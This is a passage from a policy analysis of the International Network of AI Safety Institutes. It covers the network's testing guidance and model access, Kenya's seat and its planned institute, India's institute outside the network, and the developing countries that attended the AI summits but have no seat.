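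The members also listed five unsettled questions, and UK AISI reported that by July three institutes had each published a paper on one of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and surroundings, when most methods test only the model. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but would withhold material that could help an attacker, such as data sets on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks. The French institute's paper, on working with limited resources, may be the most useful to a government with a small team. The institute recommended first asking which decision the results will inform, then running light tests to see whether a longer study is worthwhile.

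The best-practice guidance, also from July 2026, is more detailed. It covers how to set an objective, choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and find faults. Much of this would have helped the pilot's testers.

All these documents are public, including the reports on the three exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry updated in June 2026, directs readers to the report on the second exercise. The testers also put the data sets and scoring methods from that exercise into Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. Because both models have open weights, a laboratory in Lagos or São Paulo with enough computing power could repeat the exercise and add its own languages without asking permission.

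Outsiders had a small chance to influence the advice. NIST said the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including draft guidance on automated benchmark tests that was then open for public comment. NIST would decide what to do with the comments, whereas members could argue their case directly while the network's text was still in draft.

### Access to unreleased models

A seat in the network did not give a government a role in pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. This testing can affect the decision to release, and it requires the developer's consent. Reports and toolkits are of little help with it. By late 2024 some companies had arrangements with particular institutes to give them early access to models, along with technical details and safety test results. The American and British institutes had the most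 developed relationships of this kind.

In their commentary before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues considered whether the network should negotiate access for all its members. They thought this could let more institutes test models before release, let companies deal with several governments at once, and lead countries to similar rules for documentation and incident reporting. But they advised against it for now.

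Adan and colleagues were concerned first about security. Detailed technical information about an advanced model could help somebody copy it or build something dangerous, and some members might protect it less well than the American and British institutes did. They also doubted that companies and those two institutes would agree to wider sharing. Companies would probably want to choose whom they shared with, especially since one member, the EU AI Office, can enforce the law against them, and the two institutes might not want to duplicate arrangements they already had. Finally, the network could not put pressure on companies. Adan and colleagues thought developers cooperated with the American and British governments largely because the developers were located in those countries and had to take those governments into account.

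This last argument seems the hardest to answer. Countries can buy better computer security, but joining the network would not give Kenya or Australia Washington's influence over American companies. If members do not receive unreleased models through the network, the risk that a new member might leak one is a poor reason to keep a country out. The risk of leaks could still be a reason not to share sensitive test results, which Adan and colleagues treated as a separate problem. They suggested that institutes with early access could pass on some of their findings, but feared that companies would be less willing to allow testing if they expected the results to be shared.

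The published record shows no sign that the position had changed by autumn 2026. The pilot and the multilingual tests used publicly available models. The two agents in the third exercise were anonymous, and one had closed weights, but Seah and colleagues did not describe either as unreleased. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026, and neither the February consensus nor the July announcement mentioned an agreement with developers on behalf of all ten members. In their 2026 study, Adan and colleagues still recommended a more modest step, which was to give each participant in a joint exercise direct access to the models under test instead of having them rely on the leading institute's platform. Companies and governments may have made confidential arrangements, and any member, or any government outside the network, could negotiate its own agreement with a developer.

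## Kenya: the one African member

Kenya joined the network some time between May and September 2024. It did not sign the Seoul Statement, whose signatories' leaders met on the first day of the Seoul summit. It took part on the second day, when ministers from a larger group of countries issued a more general statement. On 18 September, the US Departments of Commerce and State listed Kenya as an initial member, although it had no AI safety institute. There is almost no public record of how Kenya came to join in the four months between.

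### What officials said about it

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave no reason for including Kenya. The closest it came was saying that all the members saw a need to coordinate if the benefits of AI were to be "shared equitably around the globe". The other eight countries on the list all had high incomes, and it would have been odd for a group of only rich countries to promote equity, but the department did not make that connection itself.

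Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya when the members met in San Francisco in November. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, quoted him as saying that the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, on the government's news site, reported that he told the meeting that shared approaches to safety would open the benefits of innovation to all nations. These are good reasons for Kenya to want a seat, but they do not show why the other members wanted Kenya or whether Kenya had asked to join.

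The Kenyan press has mostly credited Thigo with the country's membership. According to The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list*, Kenya became the first African member "through his leadership". The article was reporting an honour for Thigo, and journalists tend to be generous in such coverage.

Any explanation of Kenya's admission is therefore an inference. Most of the events people might cite are on record with dates, but nothing on record connects them to the admission.

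### Summits and the United Nations

Kenya attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so the organisers knew it was interested. Nigeria and Rwanda also attended both but were not admitted, so attendance cannot have decided which countries joined.

Thigo's position at the United Nations is a slightly better candidate. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general appointed him to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts who were to recommend how countries should govern AI together, according to *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* (Kwame Opoku, 2026). The appointment probably introduced Thigo to many AI policy officials in other governments. But he was one of six Africans in the group, so his membership didn't make Kenya a more obvious choice than the home countries of the other five.

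In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit and six before the American announcement, Ruto made Thigo his technology envoy. Opoku described the post as the first of its kind in Africa, so Kenya did differ from its neighbours in this respect, and the timing is consistent with the appointment having helped Kenya get invited. A government without a safety institute has no obvious office for the other members to invite, but Kenya had an official who already worked on international AI policy and answered to the president. However, most governments have a technology minister who could have done the same job.

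In the same month, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States had led the drafting, and Opoku listed Kenya among the original co-sponsors. The Standard credited Thigo with a key role in the adoption. American diplomats would have had reason to remember Kenya's early support, but this is weak evidence for why Kenya was admitted, since more than 120 states eventually sponsored the text and none voted against it.

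### Relations with Washington

Ruto's relations with the American government were unusually good in 2024. President Biden received him on a state visit in May, in the same week as the Seoul summit, and announced that he would make Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a status no other country in sub-Saharan Africa had. The status brings defence privileges and is unrelated to AI. But when the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the network four months later as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", Kenya had recently become a formal ally, unlike Nigeria and Rwanda.

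This seems the best available explanation for why the organisers chose Kenya over another African country. It accounts for the timing and for the American role, since the State Department, which manages relations with Kenya, announced the list together with Commerce. It is still an inference, because the two departments did not mention the visit or Kenya's new status when they named the members.

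American goodwill would not explain why the other members agreed to admit Kenya, but some of them were already involved in its AI policy. In the acknowledgments to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), a senior official thanked the EU, the German development ministry, the British foreign office and a Canadian government research agency for their support. The EU and Germany paid for the document. Opoku dated the start of the consultations to April 2024, so at least three of the other members, the EU, Britain and Canada, were backing Kenya's plans for AI at around the time it joined. They had no obvious reason to object to Kenya and would have had contacts in Nairobi. However, donors support technology policy in many African countries, so this involvement gave the other members a reason to accept Kenya but little reason to choose it over its neighbours.

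### One seat for a continent

The organisers may also have wanted a developing country and looked for a convenient one. Kenya is the only member that the World Bank classed as low- or middle-income in 2024. CSIS argued that developing countries could point out risks that the existing members and their companies had missed, and that it was better to bring them in early.

Appearances were another argument for admitting Kenya, since a network of rich countries that hoped others would adopt its methods would look better with an African member. But one seat for a continent of 54 countries is open to the charge of tokenism, and some of the record fits that charge. Kenya has not led a joint testing exercise or run the models in one, and no other African country has joined.

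Kenyan staff checked the Kiswahili responses in the second exercise and wrote some of the fraud tasks for the third, which a member kept only for show would not have needed to do. The organisers could still have chosen Kenya for appearances and gained a useful colleague anyway, but their thinking in the summer of 2024 remains unknown.

### The argument that Kenya earned its place

Opoku called Kenya's rise in AI diplomacy "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning", not just luck or convenience. He attributed it to three choices: Kenya created an office for technology diplomacy, obtained positions on the bodies that shape international norms, and used its role as a host of international meetings to set their agendas. He thought coordination, not money, separated Kenya from most African countries. He advised other African governments to "actively pursue membership rather than wait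 to be invited".

The first of these choices, Ruto's appointment of the envoy, came before the Americans drew up their list, as did Thigo's place on the UN advisory body, so both could have helped Kenya get in. But much of what Opoku admired came later. Kenya published its national AI strategy in March 2025, and its main success as a host, a resolution on the environmental effects of AI at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, dates from December 2025. Kenya had joined the network in 2024, so neither can have helped it get in, though membership may well have helped with both.

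Opoku also argued that Kenya understood the need for a "domestic foundation" under its diplomacy, but his own figures count against this as an explanation for the seat. Fifteen other African countries launched national AI strategies before Kenya did, and none of them is a member. In September 2024 Kenya had neither a strategy nor an institute, so it did not have the most developed AI policy on paper among African governments.

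Opoku founded an index that measures how well African countries govern AI, and he presented Kenya as a model for the others, so he has some stake in the view that governments can earn such positions by following set steps. His advice to pursue membership also assumes that there is a way to apply, but the network has published no application procedure.

Orwongo (2026), in the newspaper article *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, offered a related explanation of Kenya's wider strategy. Kenya concentrates on multilateral forums, in this account, because smaller countries have more influence there than in direct dealings with large powers. This describes Kenya's work at the UN fairly well, but it does not apply to the network, because two departments of one large power announced who belonged to it, whereas every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly. Orwongo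 also overstated Kenya's record in at least one respect, by crediting it with leading the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact alongside Sweden, when Sweden's co-lead was Zambia.

Even at the Environment Assembly, Kenya did not get everything it wanted. Orwongo reported that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to the water and energy that AI systems consume.

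The argument that Kenya was admitted because of its deliberate diplomacy is therefore partly right. By the spring of 2024 its government had made itself visible and easy to work with, and the Americans might not have thought of it otherwise. But other governments were visible too, and Kenya did not control the decision.

### Who sits in Kenya's seat

Technical institutes represent most members in the network, but Kenya sent its envoy to the first meeting. Neither KBC nor Mabonga named a Kenyan institute or scientific office that he represented. His office appears to hold Kenya's seat. According to Opoku, it belongs to both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and serves as Kenya's diplomatic mission for new technologies.

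A diplomatic office fits awkwardly with the members' description of themselves in November 2024 as technical organisations. It can negotiate and pass invitations on to specialists, but it does not test models. Even the looser American wording of September 2024, which allowed an equivalent scientific office, would cover it only on a very generous reading, but the other members evidently did not object.

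The arrangement was still in place in September 2026, when the top civil servant at the foreign ministry signed a declaration on responsible AI with the American developer Anthropic on Kenya's behalf and Thigo witnessed it. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Kenya was running its AI partnerships through the foreign ministry, not the ministry responsible for digital technology, and treating AI capability "as a diplomatic asset". An office of this kind can bring in partners quickly, but the technical staff who take part in joint tests may work elsewhere on temporary assignments, so what they learn may not stay in one place as it would at an institute with permanent evaluators.

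### The plan for an institute

Kenya's national AI strategy includes a plan for a safety institute. The digital ministry launched the strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. The governance section sets out three projects for developing risk and safety frameworks: to write local ethical and safety standards, to enforce them through safety audits and conformity assessments (checks that a product meets a standard), and to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute".

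CSIS had taken the inclusion of Kenya, France and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way. The order of events suggests that joining the network can encourage a government to build the institution that membership seems to require. However, the Kenyan consultations had begun before the country joined and might have produced the same plan anyway.

The table that lists the institute gives no opening date, budget or responsible ministry. The government did set deadlines elsewhere in the strategy. For example, it plans to build three new AI data centres and a national chip factory within five years. It measures progress on safety by the number of safety and ethics policies and regulations it adopts, so it could fully meet that measure without opening an institute or testing any models.

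The first two projects also differ from what the network does. An auditor checks a product against existing rules, while the network's members mostly try to find out what a model can do and how reliably anyone can measure it, which has to come before such rules. A Kenyan institute could do both, but the strategy has no details on what it would test.

Kenya's worries about AI overlap only partly with those of the larger institutes. The government listed eight concerns of its citizens, including lost jobs, unequal access to technology, foreign companies' use of Kenyan data, and bias or surveillance. It also warned of automated cyber-attacks and disinformation. It did not list the danger of a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, which were among Britain's main reasons for creating its institute. The third joint exercise covered fraud and leaks of personal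 data, which are much closer to Kenyan priorities. This might explain why Kenya contributed its own fraud tests, and it is an argument for having members with different worries.

### No institute by the autumn of 2026

Eighteen months after the strategy appeared, there was no public sign that the government had opened the institute. The government had been working on other AI policy, some of it behind schedule.

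A government committee planned to finish a national AI policy by June 2026, according to the African technology news site iAfrica. In September, an official responsible for information security said that the draft was still being validated and that the public would be able to comment afterwards (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

On 30 June the cabinet created a standing committee on AI. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes its mandate as steering the strategy, coordinating ministries and putting safeguards in place. The committee could decide to fund an institute. Since ministers will not evaluate models themselves, that may be its most useful contribution to safety testing.

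Kenya also published a bill that month to regulate AI. *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a note from the accounting firm EY, explained that the bill would set up an independent AI commissioner and place extra requirements on high-risk systems. If parliament passed it, Kenya would have a regulator, not a testing institute, though the regulator would soon need somebody who could test AI systems. The International Science Council (2026) noted that Kenya meanwhile had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019.

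Several Kenyan centres have names that could mislead a reader looking for a safety institute. The African Centre for Technology Studies, a think tank in Nairobi, launched a non-governmental AI institute for research, policy and training. Mboyah, in *Kenya’s Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research*, described it as the first of its kind in the country. In December 2025 Thigo opened an AI centre of excellence at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology. The university calls it Kenya's national AI hub (JKUAT, 2026), but the centre's full name gives its purpose as "capacity building in Africa". Onyeagoro (2026) reported in February that Kenyan and German officials had discussed a third centre, for applied AI, which would work on research and education. The talks also covered responsible governance.

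A government can build a safety institute on an existing body, as Singapore did with a university research centre, and Kenya has universities with AI courses and laboratories that could supply people for one. Funding is a harder problem. According to the International Science Council, most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. An institute that relied on the companies whose models it tested would struggle to convince people that it was independent, and foreign governments might set the priorities of an institute they funded.

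The agreement with Anthropic raises the same difficulty. It covers AI safety and evaluation, training, research and public services. In Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026), Thigo said it would strengthen "Kenya's capacity to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies". iAfrica pointed out that the parties had announced no money, computing power or timetable. Elizabeth Kelly, who had been director of the American institute when Kenya joined the network, signed for Anthropic. Kenya may learn a good deal from a developer's own evaluators, but a company is unlikely to teach a government to distrust the company's results, as outside testers sometimes must.

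Kenya has asked for more than its membership in the network provides. On 21 September 2026, Ruto joined the leaders of Canada and Australia, two other members, and representatives of countries outside the network in a statement on advanced AI. Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also wanted governments to develop common standards so that countries could assess advanced systems with the necessary expertise, and the UN's members to consider a global institution for the most advanced AI. If companies did give evaluators access, the Kenyan government could make better use of it with an institute of its own.

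That institute may serve other African countries as well as Kenya. Four days before the statement, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that the country would lead an effort for the continent. It also reported, citing Thigo, that the talks had gained momentum after Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, devoted a session to AI safety at a summit in Nairobi. Adan and her colleagues had suggested in 2024 that one regional institute could represent many countries. An African institute of that kind would spread the cost, and governments without a seat could influence the network's tests through Kenya if they trusted it to speak for them.

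## India: its own institute, but not on the list of members

In May 2024 India was in much the same position as Kenya. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that India's government had attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In Seoul it joined the ministers' general statement but did not sign the Seoul Statement. Four months later the American departments put Kenya on the first list of members and left India off it. India has since announced a safety institute, while Kenya has only planned one. India has also hosted a global summit where the network's members intended to meet, but it was still not on the list that UK AISI published in July 2026.

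### An institute on the hub-and-spoke model

India was already working on an institute when the network first met in San Francisco. Less than four weeks earlier, on 25 October 2024, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) cited reports that the government was taking steps to create one, which would develop standards, identify risks and share information with other countries. By the time of the meeting, India's plans were at least as clear as those of Australia and Kenya, which were members.

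In December a member of India's upper house, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select the institute's members. The junior minister, Jitin Prasada, answered neither question directly. His reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentions a consultation with industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, an account of discussions about the design, reported a consensus against regulatory powers. Without those powers, India's institute would resemble those of most network members more than the EU's does.

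The minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from the government's e-governance division. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme to develop and spread AI, was to incubate it. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke model", in which research institutions, universities and companies would join a central hub and take on projects.

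The hub began looking for partners on 9 May 2025 and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Under IndiaAI's published terms, each partner would set up its own "cell", and the central institute would assign work to the cells according to their expertise. Universities, start-ups, larger companies and government agencies could all apply. The institute's mandate was to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidance suited to India, train people, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

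This design suits a country with many technical universities and little money for a central staff. But if the cells are to test commercial models, a company with an interest in the results could also be a partner in the institute.

### Budget and projects

The published figures cover the whole safety programme, not just the institute. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists 20.46 crore rupees (204.6 million) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar. That was about US$2.5 million at the exchange rate of March 2024, when the cabinet approved the mission, and roughly 0.2% of the mission's total budget. Even if the institute received all of it, it would have about half a million dollars a year, a twentieth of what CSIS gave as typical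 for an established institute. Partner universities may contribute staff and laboratories not counted in this figure, and Indian salaries are lower, but the gap is too large for either to close.

The pillar's first eight projects were under way before Vaishnaw announced the institute. They include methods for making a trained model forget some of its data, ways to reduce bias in health care systems, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, and a framework for assessing the transparency and risks of large language models. The ministry chose five more in October 2025, on subjects such as deepfake detection, bias and security evaluation, according to Drishti IAS's *Safe and Trusted AI Ecosystem in India* (2025), an exam-coaching site's digest of a government release. Most of these projects build tools. The language model framework and the security evaluations are probably closest to what the network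 does.

Officials have given inconsistent accounts of whether the institute exists. In November 2025 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote in the foreword to the government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the mission "has instituted" it. Three months later, the government press office's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (PIB, 2026) listed it among the new bodies the guidelines recommended establishing. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work.

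The ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026, according to Rudra Chaudhuri's October article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Chaudhuri, an analyst at an initiative linked to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote that India could not yet test models for itself. A few days later, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, spoke of adding to the 13 existing projects after the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). Most likely, India had funded projects under the institute's name but not yet an organisation with a head and permanent evaluators.

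In April 2026 the ministry did set up the two other bodies that the guidelines had proposed, a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of technical and policy experts, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026).

The unfinished institute cannot by itself explain why India had no seat, since France, Australia and Kenya all joined without one.

### Invited, refused or never asked

None of the Indian government statements, parliamentary papers and press reports cited here mentions an invitation to India, an application from it, or a refusal by either side. India may never have been asked, or it may have declined privately. It may also have shown interest, but the members did not agree to admit it.

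The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are the strongest evidence of what India wanted. The ministry appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft them. They recommend that the safety institute "anchor India's participation in global forums", and give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. Their list of the institute's functions includes representing India there and making sure that India's perspectives on "scale, diversity and inclusion" are reflected.

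India was not a member at this point, though a reader could easily take the passage to mean that it was. The network still had the same ten members a month later. The passage recommends which Indian body should do a job, and "participation" need not mean membership, since outsiders had attended the San Francisco meeting. Still, the committee would hardly have named the network twice if it thought the network was only for other countries. The guidelines make it unlikely that India was opposed in principle to working with the network by late 2025, but they do not show what its government thought in the summer of 2024, when the organisers drew up the list.

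Another document suggests that India had little to do with the network in its first months. When the parliamentary committee asked the ministry about its international partnerships on AI, the ministry gave a long answer, apparently in early 2025, that did not mention the network. The answer covered India's founding membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of countries that share a set of principles for trustworthy AI, and its role as lead chair in 2024. It also covered the G20, the Bletchley Declaration, attendance at Seoul, India's support for the American resolution on AI at the UN, and the possibility that the ministry would attend an informal GPAI meeting on the margins of the Paris summit. An official who listed possible attendance at a side meeting would probably also have listed an application or invitation to join a new international body, unless it was confidential.

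Commentary from the time can mislead about India's membership. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* advised the future institute on what to do "as part of this global network". The phrase follows a sentence about the Seoul ministerial statement, so it refers to the larger group of 27 countries and the EU that had supported that statement. PWOnlyIAS's *India's Voice must Resonate in Global AI Conversations*, an exam-coaching digest of an editorial, did mean the International Network and urged India to take an active part in it. The digest is a weak source and wrongly says the network sets universal regulations, but it shows that the idea of joining had reached the general Indian debate.

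### Reasons to join and reasons to stay out

The officials and analysts quoted here did not argue that India should stay out of the network. A reader might infer some reluctance from their views on safety and diplomacy, but those views have to be weighed against what India did.

The first is that India means something different by AI safety. IndiaAI wanted its institute to work on approaches "relevant to the developing world", and *AI in the Indian Parliament*, a newsletter from the responsible AI centre CeRAI, called for an "India-centric understanding of AI and safety" in global talks. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for a risk framework based on evidence of actual harm in India and, other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint". Bias is prominent in the Indian programme, while Britain's institute no longer focuses on it.

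Yet the two ideas of safety overlap a good deal. The guidelines also cover threats to national security and the loss of control over AI systems. For loss of control, they recommend human review of critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers where a system acts too fast for people to follow. The network has tested models for fraud and in several languages, and India cares about both. Different priorities would be a reason for India to argue inside the network for different tests. Tech Policy Press hoped India would do so when it wrote of a bridge between developed and developing nations.

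A more political explanation is that India wanted to avoid aligning itself with any bloc. It has a long tradition of avoiding formal alliances, and an Indian diplomat might well have disliked the American talk of "allies and like-minded partners". But India had helped to found GPAI, whose members also come together around shared values, and had supported the American resolution at the UN. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reported on 18 November that India had joined a US-led declaration on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. Policy may have changed in the two years after the network was founded, but the declaration shows that American leadership alone does not keep India out of an AI initiative, even on a subject more sensitive than benchmark scoring.

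The main argument for joining is that India could influence testing methods. Chaudhuri warned that India "risks becoming a rule-taker" and wrote that a voice in international forums "without evidence carries little weight". He also expected the leading safety institutes to endorse whatever safety standards the AI companies agreed among themselves. India would then have to accept tests it had no part in designing, for models that hundreds of millions of its people might use.

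The network had no Indian member when it tested models in Telugu and Hindi, which supports his point. Indian evaluators could have checked the automated grades and written tasks about the frauds that people in India face.

India might not have had much to contribute at first. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, said at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Chaudhuri was a little more hopeful because he knew of work on benchmarks for India, but he thought they would be of limited use without an institution to run them. Kenya's admission suggests that India would not have needed benchmarks to join, and joint tests are one way for a new team to learn how to build them.

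Chaudhuri wrote that standards were emerging in a US-led initiative called Pax Silica, a UN dialogue on AI governance, a Chinese-led cooperation organisation, and agreements among the companies. Oddly, he did not name the network, perhaps for lack of space or because he did not expect a voluntary technical forum to matter much.

Others saw a commercial opportunity. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the Paris-based advocacy group AI Safety Connect, compared AI testing with India's success in making and testing generic drugs. His colleague Cyrus Hodes estimated that safety and security tools could be worth $300 billion to India, from a total AI market of more than $1.5 trillion by 2030. The article doesn't explain why India would win a fifth of that market, and the estimate comes from a group whose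 work is promoting AI safety. The idea of an Indian testing industry is sensible enough, but India could build one without joining the network, whose guidance anyone can use for free.

### The Delhi summit of February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi was the best opportunity for closer contact. Before it, UK AISI wrote that the members would meet there to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real-world uses, and agree priorities for the next phase of their work. In July, UK AISI described the Seoul meeting and the guidance completed around it but did not mention a meeting in Delhi, so it is unclear what the members agreed there and whether Indian officials sat in.

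India's main announcement on shared testing at the summit was the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which Vaishnaw unveiled. The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*, an agency report based on the organisers' release, quotes Hodes describing them as commitments on "data insights and multilingual evaluations". Multilingual evaluation is close to the network's work. But these were promises, and somebody still needs to check the evaluations. India's institute could eventually do that, or the network could.

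Hodes welcomed the commitments but asked for more. He thought they left out "how risks are assessed before deployment", how companies make safety decisions, and how anyone holds those companies to account.

He was speaking at an event on the sidelines of the summit, where a representative of CAISI, the American institute, also joined a panel. At the same event, Duddilla Sridhar Babu, the IT minister of the Indian state of Telangana, objected to the idea that developing countries were waiting for others to write safety standards, saying, "We are writing them here."

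The national government presented the summit mainly as an event about the use of AI. In March, Prasada told the upper house that India was working with international organisations, industry and universities to solve practical problems and improve public services (KNN India, *India Working With Global Partners For Inclusive Use Of AI*, 2026). Joint testing could have been part of this work, but it was not the main focus.

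### After the summit

In July 2026, the month the network's members met in Seoul, Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that India was committed to making AI "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). India is entitled to a seat at the UN, but the UN does not offer technical staff from other institutes with whom an Indian team could compare test results.

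By October Indian officials were more worried about being left out of talks between the United States and China than about being left out of the network. The two countries had just agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks. Shrivastava said it was "very important" that India and other countries take part in the consultations that would lead to rules. Membership of the network would not have given India that say in regulation.

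The July list is still the latest official evidence of who belongs to the network. Mint and IANS reported steps on domestic committees and supply chains in November, but these did not make India a member.

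## Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and other summit participants left out

Eleven countries that the World Bank classed as low- or middle-income in 2024, including India, signed a joint text at the Bletchley or Seoul summit. Of the eleven, only Kenya was admitted to the network.

### Thirty countries and nine seats

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the ministers' statement of 22 May 2024, which came from 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland are only on the first list, while Mexico and New Zealand are only on the second, though New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. Together, the lists name 30 countries. All nine countries in the network are on both lists,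 and the other 21 have no seat of their own.

The lists may omit a few participants. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that 30 countries were due to send representatives to the ministers' session, three more than joined the statement. Brazil, China and Ireland would make up the difference, so they may have attended without signing.

Nineteen of the 30 countries were rich. Eight of those have their own seats, and Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are represented through the EU's. Chile, Israel, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have no representation. In total, 13 of the 19 rich countries are represented, compared with one of the 11 developing ones. This does not prove that the organisers selected by income, since the rich countries were also more likely to have an institute or to have signed the Seoul Statement.

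The table lists the eleven developing countries. Much of the evidence for November 2024 comes from *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), a proposal that the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio prepared with the foreign-policy think tank CEBRI. It counts eight AI safety institutes from the period between the Bletchley summit and the Paris summit of February 2025, all in network members. "Unclear" marks countries that may have created a body since then.

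| Country | Text joined | Institute or equivalent in November 2024 | Institute or equivalent in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bletchley | No institute | No institute as of September 2025; an AI centre at the national measurement agency |
| China | Bletchley | State-backed research and evaluation bodies | State-backed research and evaluation bodies |
| India | Both | Planned | Announced in January 2025; not yet formally constituted |
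| Indonesia | Both | None known | None known; part of a regional AI safety network |
| Kenya (member) | Both | None | Planned |
| Mexico | Seoul | None known | Unclear |
| Nigeria | Both | No safety institute; a state AI research centre | The same centre; a National AI Trust |
| Philippines | Both | None known | Unclear; part of a regional AI safety network |
| Rwanda | Both | None known | Unclear |
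| Türkiye | Both | None known | Unclear |
| Ukraine | Both | None known | Unclear |

In November 2024 Kenya's position looked much like that of Indonesia or Rwanda, and weaker than Nigeria's.

The share of developing countries with a seat depends on how "developing" is defined. Many diplomats would use membership of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Countries join it by political choice and can stay after they become rich. Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are members, while Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine are not. By this definition, two of eleven countries, Kenya and Singapore, gained a seat (or two of twelve if China counts, which works with the group but does not call itself a member). This doubles the share to about 18%, but only because of Singapore, which has one of the highest incomes per person in the world. A stricter definition,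 which excludes the World Bank's upper-middle-income countries, leaves India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. One of these five, Kenya, has a seat.

### Countries at neither summit

Most developing countries are on neither list. The figures below count sovereign states. Those for Southeast Asia include the ten countries in Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*, plus Timor-Leste.

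| Region | Countries | On at least one list | On neither | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| South Asia | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Southeast Asia | 11 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

In these four regions, 96 of 106 countries joined neither text, including Pakistan, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa, Argentina, Malaysia and Vietnam. By the time the organisers chose the network's members, the summits had narrowed the choice to a much smaller group of governments that did not include these countries.

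### What the absent countries had agreed to

At Bletchley, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia resolved with the other participants to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The participants also wanted to extend their cooperation to more countries. The network that ten members launched a year later was much narrower than that wording suggests, but it did not break the declaration, because the participants had said that the inclusive network would encompass smaller groupings as well as global ones. They might also have regarded the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment involving 30 countries, as the more inclusive part of the work.

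The Seoul ministers came closer to describing the network's tasks. They planned to share good practice and evaluation data sets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognised that testing had to take account of different cultures and languages. Nigeria, Indonesia, Rwanda and the Philippines signed the statement on the same terms as Kenya. The ministers did not mention a network, so the statement gave none of these countries a right to join one, but their governments had agreed to do this kind of work before the Americans drew up their list.

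### Brazil

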